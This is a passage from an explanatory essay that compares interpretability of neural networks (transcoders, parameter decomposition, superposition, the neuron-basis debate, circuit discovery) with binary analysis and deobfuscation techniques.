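An autoencoder trained at the same place would receive *y* and reproduce it. A transcoder has to compute the layer's output from its input, so each of its latents connects a pattern in the input to an effect on the output. Researchers can then follow a computation through the layer from latent to latent. Transcoders seem to be no less accurate than autoencoders. On the image generator FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two at six places in the network and finds transcoders equal or slightly better when the number of active latents is the same.

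In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether a transcoder's latents are closer than an autoencoder's to the units that a network uses. They built a five-layer language model, trained on children's stories, whose MLP layers keep at most 8 of their 8,192 neurons active for each token. The output of such a layer is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. For each neuron's output vector, they then found the closest direction that each method had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder.

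The transcoder's match was still well short of 1, even though it had two advantages. The layer it was imitating has almost the same formula as a transcoder, unlike ordinary MLP layers, and it used settings that nobody would know for an ordinary network.

### Splitting the parameters themselves

A transcoder replaces a layer with a different function that behaves similarly. Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, or subcomponents:

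$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which is about the simplest kind of matrix. It measures how much of the direction $V_c$ its input contains and outputs that amount of the direction $U_c$. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The difficulty is that one matrix has endlessly many such sums. Even a matrix that leaves its input unchanged can be split in different ways:

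$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Both sums are exact and all four pieces have rank one. To choose between splits, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces must add up to the original weights. An extra piece holds any remainder, and training keeps it small.
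- Minimality: as few pieces as possible should matter for any one token. A separate network predicts the causal importance of each piece, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the pieces that matter must be enough to produce the output, whichever of the other pieces are present.
- Simplicity: each piece should contain as little machinery as possible. Rank one already limits this, and an extra penalty on pieces that matter for many tokens encourages training to separate unrelated jobs.

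The third requirement is the most demanding. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important. Training cannot try every combination of removals, so it tries some at random and also searches for the one that does the most damage, which is the adversarial part.

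The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 did anything. On average, 205 of these mattered for a given token. Many have a recognizable role. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", for example, and another to forms of the verb "to be". The method also found structure that crosses architectural boundaries. One pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens through several attention heads at once. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other removal of this kind had that effect.

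The decomposition is far from exact. When the model runs only on the pieces marked as important, it predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. The third requirement holds only partly, because a longer search still finds combinations that wreck the output. For a given number of active units, the method reproduces the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but no better than transcoders trained with the same objective. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 67 million parameters.

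### Feature splitting

Researchers must choose in advance how many latents an autoencoder or transcoder will learn, and the latents change with that number. Leask and colleagues recount a case from 2023 in which an autoencoder had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger autoencoder had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, called absorption, a general latent stays off for some inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for words beginning with "e" might stay off for "elephant" because "elephant" has its own latent.

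The sparsity penalty encourages such changes. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Both can reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second is sparser, so training favors it. The larger autoencoder then has a "blue square" latent even though the network represents "blue" and "square" separately.

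Some researchers try to fix splitting and absorption by changing the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes both problems to penalties computed separately for each example, and adds a term that encourages consistency across examples.

Adversarial parameter decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and the number in use barely changed. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The third requirement explains the difference. If training split one mechanism into many narrow pieces and marked only one as important at a time, the other pieces would have to be harmless when present, but they would all add to the same output and make it too large.

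A count that settles by itself has an advantage over one that a researcher chooses, but it doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones. The researchers saw signs that some subcomponents still did two unrelated jobs. It is also debatable whether splitting is an error. A set of latents with "cats" and another with "Siamese cats" and "Persian cats" could both describe the network correctly at different levels of detail.

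### No compiler to consult

When people disagree about an instruction in a binary, they can settle it by checking the compiler's record or running the program. Training leaves no record of which units it created, if it created any, so researchers can only check whether a proposed set has the properties they would expect of the right one. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). The instructions of an ordinary program come close to meeting this definition, but autoencoder latents have none of the three properties.

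The latents that sparse autoencoders learn are not unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders learn different latents even when they differ only in their random starting values. To test whether a set of latents is complete, Leask and colleagues took latents from an autoencoder with 1,536 of them and inserted them one at a time into an autoencoder with 768. Latents unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so its set was incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down further, they trained another autoencoder on the directions that an existing one had learned. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

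Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether two latents are the same. Wijayadi and colleagues could count two instructions as the same if they matched and had the same address. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or have directions at right angles but be active on exactly the same inputs. Comparing directions can therefore give the opposite result from comparing activations, even when the autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly.

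Researchers usually use artificial data in place of a compiler. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made up 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed a few at a time to produce fake activations. Three popular kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 70% of the variation in these activations while finding almost none of the true directions. A fourth kind, TopK, found nearly all of them in one version of the test. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right units. But such a test only shows how a method would perform if networks stored features the way the test assumes, which is disputed.

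Running a real network helps less than running a binary. A processor executes only some of the bytes in a binary, so a run shows where the instructions are. An ordinary network uses all its matrices on every input, so a run confirms operations that were already known but doesn't show how to divide the network into units. Removing a proposed unit and watching the output is more informative. Bushnaq and colleagues built that test into their training, but more than one set of units may pass it.

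Disassembly depends on the bytes having a correct division into instructions, which the processor determines. Nothing comparable ensures that a network has one correct set of units. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves note that people would first have to accept that networks beyond toy examples have "ground truth" mechanisms. Leask and colleagues are also unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest training autoencoders of several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

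## Obfuscated code and superposition

Compilers make programs hard to read as a side effect of making them fast. Some malware authors also do this deliberately to slow down analysts, and some software companies do it to protect license checks. They use an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites code so that it behaves exactly as before but takes much longer to understand.

Superposition can look like a natural form of obfuscation. If features overlap, a single neuron may respond to a mixture that makes no sense by itself, and researchers have to separate the features before they can read the network. They disagree about whether features really overlap in this way, and the disagreement intensified in October 2026.

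### How obfuscators hide a program's logic

An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same outcome, although the code doesn't make this obvious. For example, *x*(*x* + 1) is even for every whole number *x*, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. An obfuscator can use this fact to add a branch that never runs:

```c
if (x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0)
    real_work();
else
    junk();
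```

A disassembler that lacks this fact has to treat `junk` as reachable. The junk can begin with a stray byte, like the E8 in the seven-byte function. Recursive descent skipped that E8, but it would decode the stray byte in `junk` as an instruction because it follows both branches of an opaque predicate.

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which blocks run. This is the string-length function after flattening:

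```c
long text_length(const char *text)
{
    long count = 0;
    int state = 7;
    for (;;) {
        switch (state) {
        case 7: state = (text[count] != 0) ? 2 : 9; break;
        case 2: count = count + 1; state = 7; break;
        case 9: return count;
        }
    }
}
```

The blocks no longer lead directly to one another, because control returns to the same `switch` after each block. To find the original loop, a reader has to follow the values of `state`, which a real obfuscator would also compute indirectly.

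An obfuscator can go further by building a custom virtual machine. It invents an instruction set, translates the function into it, and adds an interpreter to run the result. The interpreter is a loop that fetches each invented instruction and runs a small piece of code called a handler. A disassembler then shows only the interpreter, because the function is now stored as data. Commercial tools such as VMProtect can vary the instruction set from one protected program to the next, so an analyst who has decoded one may have to start again on another.

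Obfuscators also disguise simple arithmetic by mixing it with operations on individual bits. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ, and AND gives 1 where both are 1. For any two whole numbers,

$$x + y = (x \text{ XOR } y) + 2\,(x \text{ AND } y)$$

In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1, so (5 XOR 3) + 2 × (5 AND 3) is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, the same as 5 + 3. This works because XOR adds each column without carrying, AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one column to the left. An obfuscator can make a single addition fill a page by applying rules like this one repeatedly.

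### Simplification, symbolic execution and tracing

Analysts can undo mixed arithmetic by simplification, replacing an expression with a shorter one that always gives the same result. For weighted sums of bitwise operations on two variables, as in the formula above, they need to compare the two expressions on only four inputs. In these, *x* and *y* are each 0 or −1, which are all zeros and all ones in binary. Bitwise operations treat every column alike, so the four inputs cover every combination of bits that a column can hold. Both sides of the formula give 0, −1, −1 and −2, which proves that they are equal for all numbers.

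In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual values and builds a formula for each result. At each branch, it passes the condition to a solver, which either finds values that satisfy the condition or proves that none exist. If the condition is that *x*(*x* + 1) is odd, the solver proves that no *x* satisfies it, and the tool can delete the junk code behind that branch. In the flattened function, the same method shows that state 2 always leads to state 7 and that state 7 leads to 2 or 9, which restores the loop. The main difficulty is that the number of possible paths can double at every branch. Obfuscators add branches for this reason, along with arithmetic that is hard for solvers.

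Analysts can also trace the program by running it and recording every instruction. The junk never appears in the recording, and the flattened blocks appear in their real order. When the obfuscation uses a virtual machine, analysts can keep only the recorded instructions whose results depend on the program's input, which removes much of the interpreter's bookkeeping. But a recording covers a single run, so it misses code that runs only on unusual inputs.

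An obfuscator has to preserve the program's behavior, so the analyst's simplified version should agree with the obfuscated code on every input. For a short piece of code, the analyst can use a solver to search for an input on which the two differ. A proof that no such input exists covers every case, even when the inputs are two 32-bit numbers and the 2^64 possible pairs are far too many to test. No general method can do this for whole programs, so analysts fall back on testing. Equivalence doesn't make the result readable, since the obfuscated code is equivalent to itself. But `x + y` is obviously simpler than a page of arithmetic, and an analyst who has proved the two equal has finished that part of the job.

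### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether networks can store more features than they have dimensions, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on invented features. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

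$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying *h* by $W^{\top}$ measures how far *h* points in each feature's direction. The bias *b* adds a constant to each measurement, and ReLU turns negative results into zero.

Without the ReLU, the network does best if it stores as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if features are often active. When features are sparse, meaning rarely active, it stores extra ones in directions that are not at right angles. In one experiment with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

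If every direction in this arrangement has length 1 and an active feature has strength 1, the feature's reading in another feature's direction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. That is about 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees. The table shows every reading before and after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

| Feature's direction | Only 0° active: before | After | 0° and 144° active: before | After |
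|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its two neighbors each get a false reading of 0.31, which the bias removes. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which the trained networks offset with slightly longer vectors.

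The right-hand columns show the error when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both active. The inactive feature between them picks up 0.31 from each, and about 0.31 is left after the bias. The two active features largely cancel each other and end up at zero, so only the inactive feature appears in the output.

No method of reading *h* could fix this, because the two active directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 pointing at 72 degrees, and the feature at 72 degrees would produce exactly the same vector if it were active alone at strength 0.62. The arrangement is still useful because such collisions are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more of the five are active together on only about 2% of inputs.

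Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values using overlapping features, and they suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. Their experiments show that superposition can happen, but they built the sparse features into the data and write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### What superposition lacks

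Obfuscators choose transformations that are hard to undo, whereas superposition arose in the toy networks only because overlapping features reduced their errors. Researchers studying superposition therefore need not worry about deliberate traps.

In other respects their position is worse. Obfuscated code has a plainer original that behaves identically. The counterpart for a network in superposition would be the larger network it supposedly simulates, but nobody trained that larger network, and it would behave differently because it would not produce the false readings in the table. Different combinations of features can also produce the same activations, so the features cannot always be recovered exactly from the activations, even in a toy network whose feature directions are all known.

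Deobfuscation therefore transfers only in part. A network has parameters and activations to untangle, but researchers can't assume that a simple, exactly equivalent version exists. They can only check whether an untangled replacement approximately matches the original, and the results are harder to interpret. If the outputs differ, the researchers may have missed something, or they may have removed noise that the original contained.

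Even if we found all the right features, the connections between them would still be difficult to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Features in different layers are connected through the residual stream. If there are more features than the stream has dimensions, multiplying out the matrices gives a nonzero connection between many unrelated features, much like the 0.31 between neighbors in the pentagon. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

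Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. These connections resemble junk code that sits in a file behind an opaque predicate and has no effect. A solver can prove that the junk code never runs, but a sample of millions of tokens can't prove that two features are never active together.

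### The case against tangled neurons

In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers have been trying to untangle something that was never tangled. He helped produce the evidence he now rejects. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

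Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, the original example of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover it from that combination. He now reports that nothing in the network recovers it, and he knows of no published circuit with the structure they assumed.

His experiments are more persuasive than his reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained the network with newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, but he did not find cars grouped with unrelated things. This is the right sort of test, because superposition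 should be most obvious in a network that has too few neurons. However, an image classifier has to sort pictures into named categories, which may make its late layers easier to interpret than the middle layers of a language model.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

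For language models he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. They count each neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, separately:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

Two studies from 2023 had reached very different results. In one, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. For example, one tool used only the text before a token, so it did not show that a neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

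The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. The *Titanic* neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge might count these separately. Cammarata acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the number as a rough indication. A harder problem is that people decide whether two responses are related after seeing both, and with some ingenuity they can connect almost anything. Watching a neuron change during training, as Cammarata did, guards against this better than finding a plausible explanation for the trained neuron.

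### Goodfire's tests on a language model

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed with a more technical study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect therefore comes from its strong activations, and researchers can largely ignore the weak ones that make neurons look confusing.

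Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, based on which earlier parts of the network had driven the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

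The study also uses random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of neurons, as baselines. They serve the same purpose as running a method on an untrained network. The strongest activations of almost any direction may have something in common, so neurons count as natural units only if they do clearly better than these mixtures.

Two other groups have reached compatible results. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to explain how it chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". With every other neuron fixed at its average activation, the model kept almost all of its preference for the right form. They also suggest that neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers often measured the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. Circuits built from those measurements were about 100 times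 as large.

The second group, Shone and Dunlap (2026), looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in the same family of models responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John. It adds the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They agree with the older view that a single fact usually involves many neurons, but report that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

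### Replies from critics

In the news report, Potts, who has defended interpretability against its skeptics, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Nanda calls the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

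Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. An analyst could name 90% of the variables in a program and still have no idea how the program works.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the measurements. The 2.9% result left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A fairer ranking of all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%, still a small share.

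inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, though in one of them only 1.4-fold. This doesn't show that individual neurons are tangled, because a larger model may simply do more things at once. It does show that clean neurons would not make a large model easy to read. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they asked about a single choice between two verb forms.

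Expert neurons may also look selective partly because of the router, which assigns tokens to experts. When inneratom-ai tested neurons in two mixture-of-experts models, they looked selective on the tokens the router had sent them and almost as selective on tokens sorted by a standard clustering method. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Part of the dispute comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of it. For example, suppose two neurons store two features, one as the vector (0.71, 0.71) and the other as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features don't interfere because their directions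 are at right angles, and adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature exactly.

Even if MLP neurons are clean, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more because it is narrower than an MLP layer and every layer has to communicate through it. She thinks superposition in both the stream and the MLP neurons would create too much interference. She also points out that adversarial parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues' method, found fewer working pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more pieces than neurons.

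Both sides usually assume that features are directions and that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Hewitt (2026) challenges this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that pushed a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task but together produced a third, unrelated one. These results show that an interpretation of a direction that is correct at one strength may be wrong at another. They don't show that the model uses its activations this way on ordinary text, because he optimized the vectors to have these effects.

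### What each view predicts

If MLP neurons are in superposition, each neuron should combine a largely arbitrary set of features. Retraining a network from different random starting values should then produce neurons that combine different features, and a network with too few neurons should combine less related ones. At least one later neuron should also recover a feature from several earlier neurons that seem unrelated to it. Finding even a few well-tested circuits that do this would seriously weaken Cammarata's argument.

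Superposition should also cause mistakes like the false reading in the pentagon when features that rarely occur together are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence in their toy networks that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

Cammarata's view implies that researchers who follow a neuron through training should see each new response in its mixture grow out of an earlier one, and that smaller networks should have broader categories. His InceptionV1 experiments support both predictions, but only for one design of image classifier. Most of the evidence from language models comes from neurons examined after training.

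If Linsefors is right, researchers will be able to read MLP neurons directly but will still need something like sparse autoencoders for the residual stream. The 90% figure is easier to test than any of these larger claims, because other people can label neurons using rules they set in advance. inneratom-ai has announced a study to do this.

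## Control flow, data flow and circuits

Understanding a program or a network takes more than understanding its individual units. An analyst reading a program also has to find out which instructions can run after which (control flow) and which values each result depends on (data flow). Binary analysis tools recover both automatically, and analysts use them to ignore most of the code. Researchers who look for circuits in a network hope to ignore most of it too, by finding a small part that accounts for one behavior.

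### Slicing a six-line program

This program works out what a customer pays, including delivery, and how many loyalty points they earn:

```
1  fee = 5
2  points = price / 10
3  if price > 50:
4      fee = 0
5  total = price + fee
6  print(total, points)
```

It has three basic blocks, or stretches of code that always run in sequence: lines 1–3, line 4, and lines 5–6. A control-flow graph has a node for each block and an arrow for each possible step between blocks. Here, one arrow leads from the first block to line 4 for prices over 50, and another leads to lines 5–6 otherwise. A third leads from line 4 to lines 5–6.

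A definition-use chain connects a line that sets a variable to a line that reads that value. To find these chains, a tool follows each value forward along the arrows until another line overwrites it. The fee from line 1 reaches line 5 along the direct arrow but not through line 4, which replaces it with 0. Line 5 therefore has two chains for `fee`, one from line 1 and one from line 4.

A backward slice is the set of lines that can affect a chosen value. For `total`, the slice starts with line 5 and follows the chains back to lines 1 and 4. It also includes line 3, which decides whether line 4 runs. Line 2 is not in the slice, so an analyst who cares only about the total can skip it. Deleting line 2 would confirm this, because the total would not change for any price.

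Analysts can also compute a dynamic slice, which covers a single run. If the price is 80, the slice contains lines 3, 4 and 5. If the price is 20, it contains only lines 1 and 5, because line 4 did not run and line 3 did not cause any other line to run. But the total would have been different if the test in line 3 had come out the other way, so a dynamic slice can miss a cause when the result depends on a line not running.

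Binaries are harder to slice than this example because programs also keep values in memory. If an instruction writes to an address that the program computes as it runs, a tool may be unable to determine which later instructions read the value. To be safe, it has to include every instruction that might read it, which makes the slice larger.

### Jumps to computed addresses

A slice also depends on an accurate control-flow graph. Indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs, leave gaps in that graph unless a tool can work out where each one might go.

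No tool can find the exact destinations of every jump in every program. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary calculation, then puts the address B in a register and jumps to it. The jump happens only if the calculation finishes, so a tool that always found the exact destinations could tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could try every state the machine can be in, but there are far too many.

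Most indirect jumps are much less devious. In their test binaries, Pang and colleagues found three types: jump tables; tail calls, in which a compiler has turned a function call at the end of another function into a jump; and jumps that programmers wrote by hand. A `switch` with four cases might compile to this:

```
cmp  rax, 3
ja   default
jmp  [table + rax*8]
```

The second instruction jumps to `default` if rax is above 3. The third reads an address from a table of eight-byte entries and jumps to that address.

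Value-set analysis finds a set of values for each register at each point in the program. The set must include every value the register can have there, but it may also include others. Before the comparison, rax could be any number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. At the third instruction it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, because `ja` jumps elsewhere if the number is larger. The jump must therefore use one of the first four entries in the table, and the tool can look up the four destinations.

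If the program checks the limit elsewhere, such as in another function, the analysis can miss it, and the set grows to include almost any number. Tools also stop early to save time. Dyninst and angr slice backward from the jump to find the code that affects it, but Dyninst goes back through at most 50 assignments and angr through at most three levels of basic blocks. Ghidra discards any jump table that appears to have more than 1,024 entries, and radare2 any with more than 512. Each of these cutoffs prevents some absurd results but can also lose real branches.

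Ordinary jumps and calls cause errors too. A call to a function that ends the program should have no arrow to the instruction after it. A tail call looks like a jump within the same function. Ghidra never treats a conditional jump as a tail call, and Pang and colleagues found that this rule alone makes it miss 21.6% of tail calls.

### The nearest things to branches in a network

A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, runs the same operations in the same order whatever the input, so its control-flow graph for one token is a single block. It has no equivalent of line 4 of the shop program, which runs only for some prices.

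An operation can still run without affecting anything later. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose ReLU outputs zero on some input. Researchers discover this by running the model on that input, whereas a control-flow graph shows an analyst which paths are possible before the program runs.

Attention is more like a branch because it selects where information comes from. It is even more like reading memory at a computed address, since the same operations follow whichever token a head attends to. But a head reads from many addresses at once, giving at least a little weight to every token it can attend to and returning a mixture. A language model's heads can't attend to later tokens, so researchers can rule those out as sources in advance, but they usually can't rule out any others.

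Mixture-of-experts models have real branches, because the router chooses which experts run for each token. These branches are in one way easier to analyze than a jump table, because the architecture specifies every possible destination. But if a model had 40 layers and chose one of eight experts in each, a token could take about 10^36 different paths.

Token-by-token generation is a loop. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and runs again until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Each pass through a dense model is a fixed series of operations, but the number of passes depends on the text. A token can also act as a branch, since a model that has just written "Yes" will continue differently from one that has written "No".

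### Pruning the data flow

Researchers know a network's data flow exactly, because the code that runs it specifies which values each operation reads. Backward slicing, which finds the parts of a program that can affect a given value, is useful in software because most of the program can't. In a network, almost every value depends on almost every earlier one through the shared residual stream, so a backward slice from the output is correct but unhelpful because it contains practically the whole model.

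Researchers instead measure how strongly one part affects another and remove the weak connections. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a way to measure a single connection, called path patching. It is a narrower form of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with its value from another input. For a connection $e_{ij}$ from component *i* to component *j*, the effect on an input *x* is

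$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

Here *f* is the model and *M* is a measure of the behavior, such as the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer. In the second term, component *j* receives a replacement value $\tilde h$ in place of *i*'s output, while every other component still receives *i*'s actual output.

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, uses this measurement to find circuits automatically:

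1. The researchers choose a behavior, a measure *M* and a threshold. They draw the model as a graph, with components such as attention heads and MLP layers as nodes.
2. Starting at the output and working backward, the algorithm patches one connection at a time.
3. If the measure changes by less than the threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and goes on to the ones that feed into it.
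4. Whatever is left at the end is the circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. People had already worked out by hand which circuit does this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, which covered all five types of component in the known circuit. This is reassuring, but the check is only as reliable as the circuit found by hand.

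Running a model again for every connection is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly *M* would change if a value changed slightly:

$$s_{ij} \approx (h - \tilde h) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

where *h* is the value that originally passed along the connection. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) puts the cost at two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The price is that a straight-line estimate can miss interactions between components. On one task the estimates explained only about 27% of the variation in the measured effects, yet this method recovers known circuits better than ACDC does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to the fact that only the ranking of connections matters, so the sizes can be wrong.

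Edge pruning, a third method, gives each connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and trains these weights to keep as few connections as possible. In GPT-2, it found circuits that were as faithful as those from the other two methods but had less than half as many connections. Researchers have also used it on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters.

### More than one sufficient circuit

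A slice contains everything that can affect a value, whereas a circuit contains just enough to reproduce a behavior. A network may have several circuits that are each enough. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six parts each compute something from the inputs, and the output is the XOR of all six:

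| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

The XOR of anything with itself is 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the network outputs $x_2$. Two circuits with no parts in common would each produce this output alone. One is $v_1$, and the other is $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, which works because $x_1$ XOR $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ is also $x_2$.

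An algorithm that removes one part at a time can also stop too early. Suppose $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ remain. Removing any one of them gives a wrong output, so the algorithm stops, even though it could have removed $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network lacks that property, since $v_1$ works alone but adding $v_2$ breaks it.

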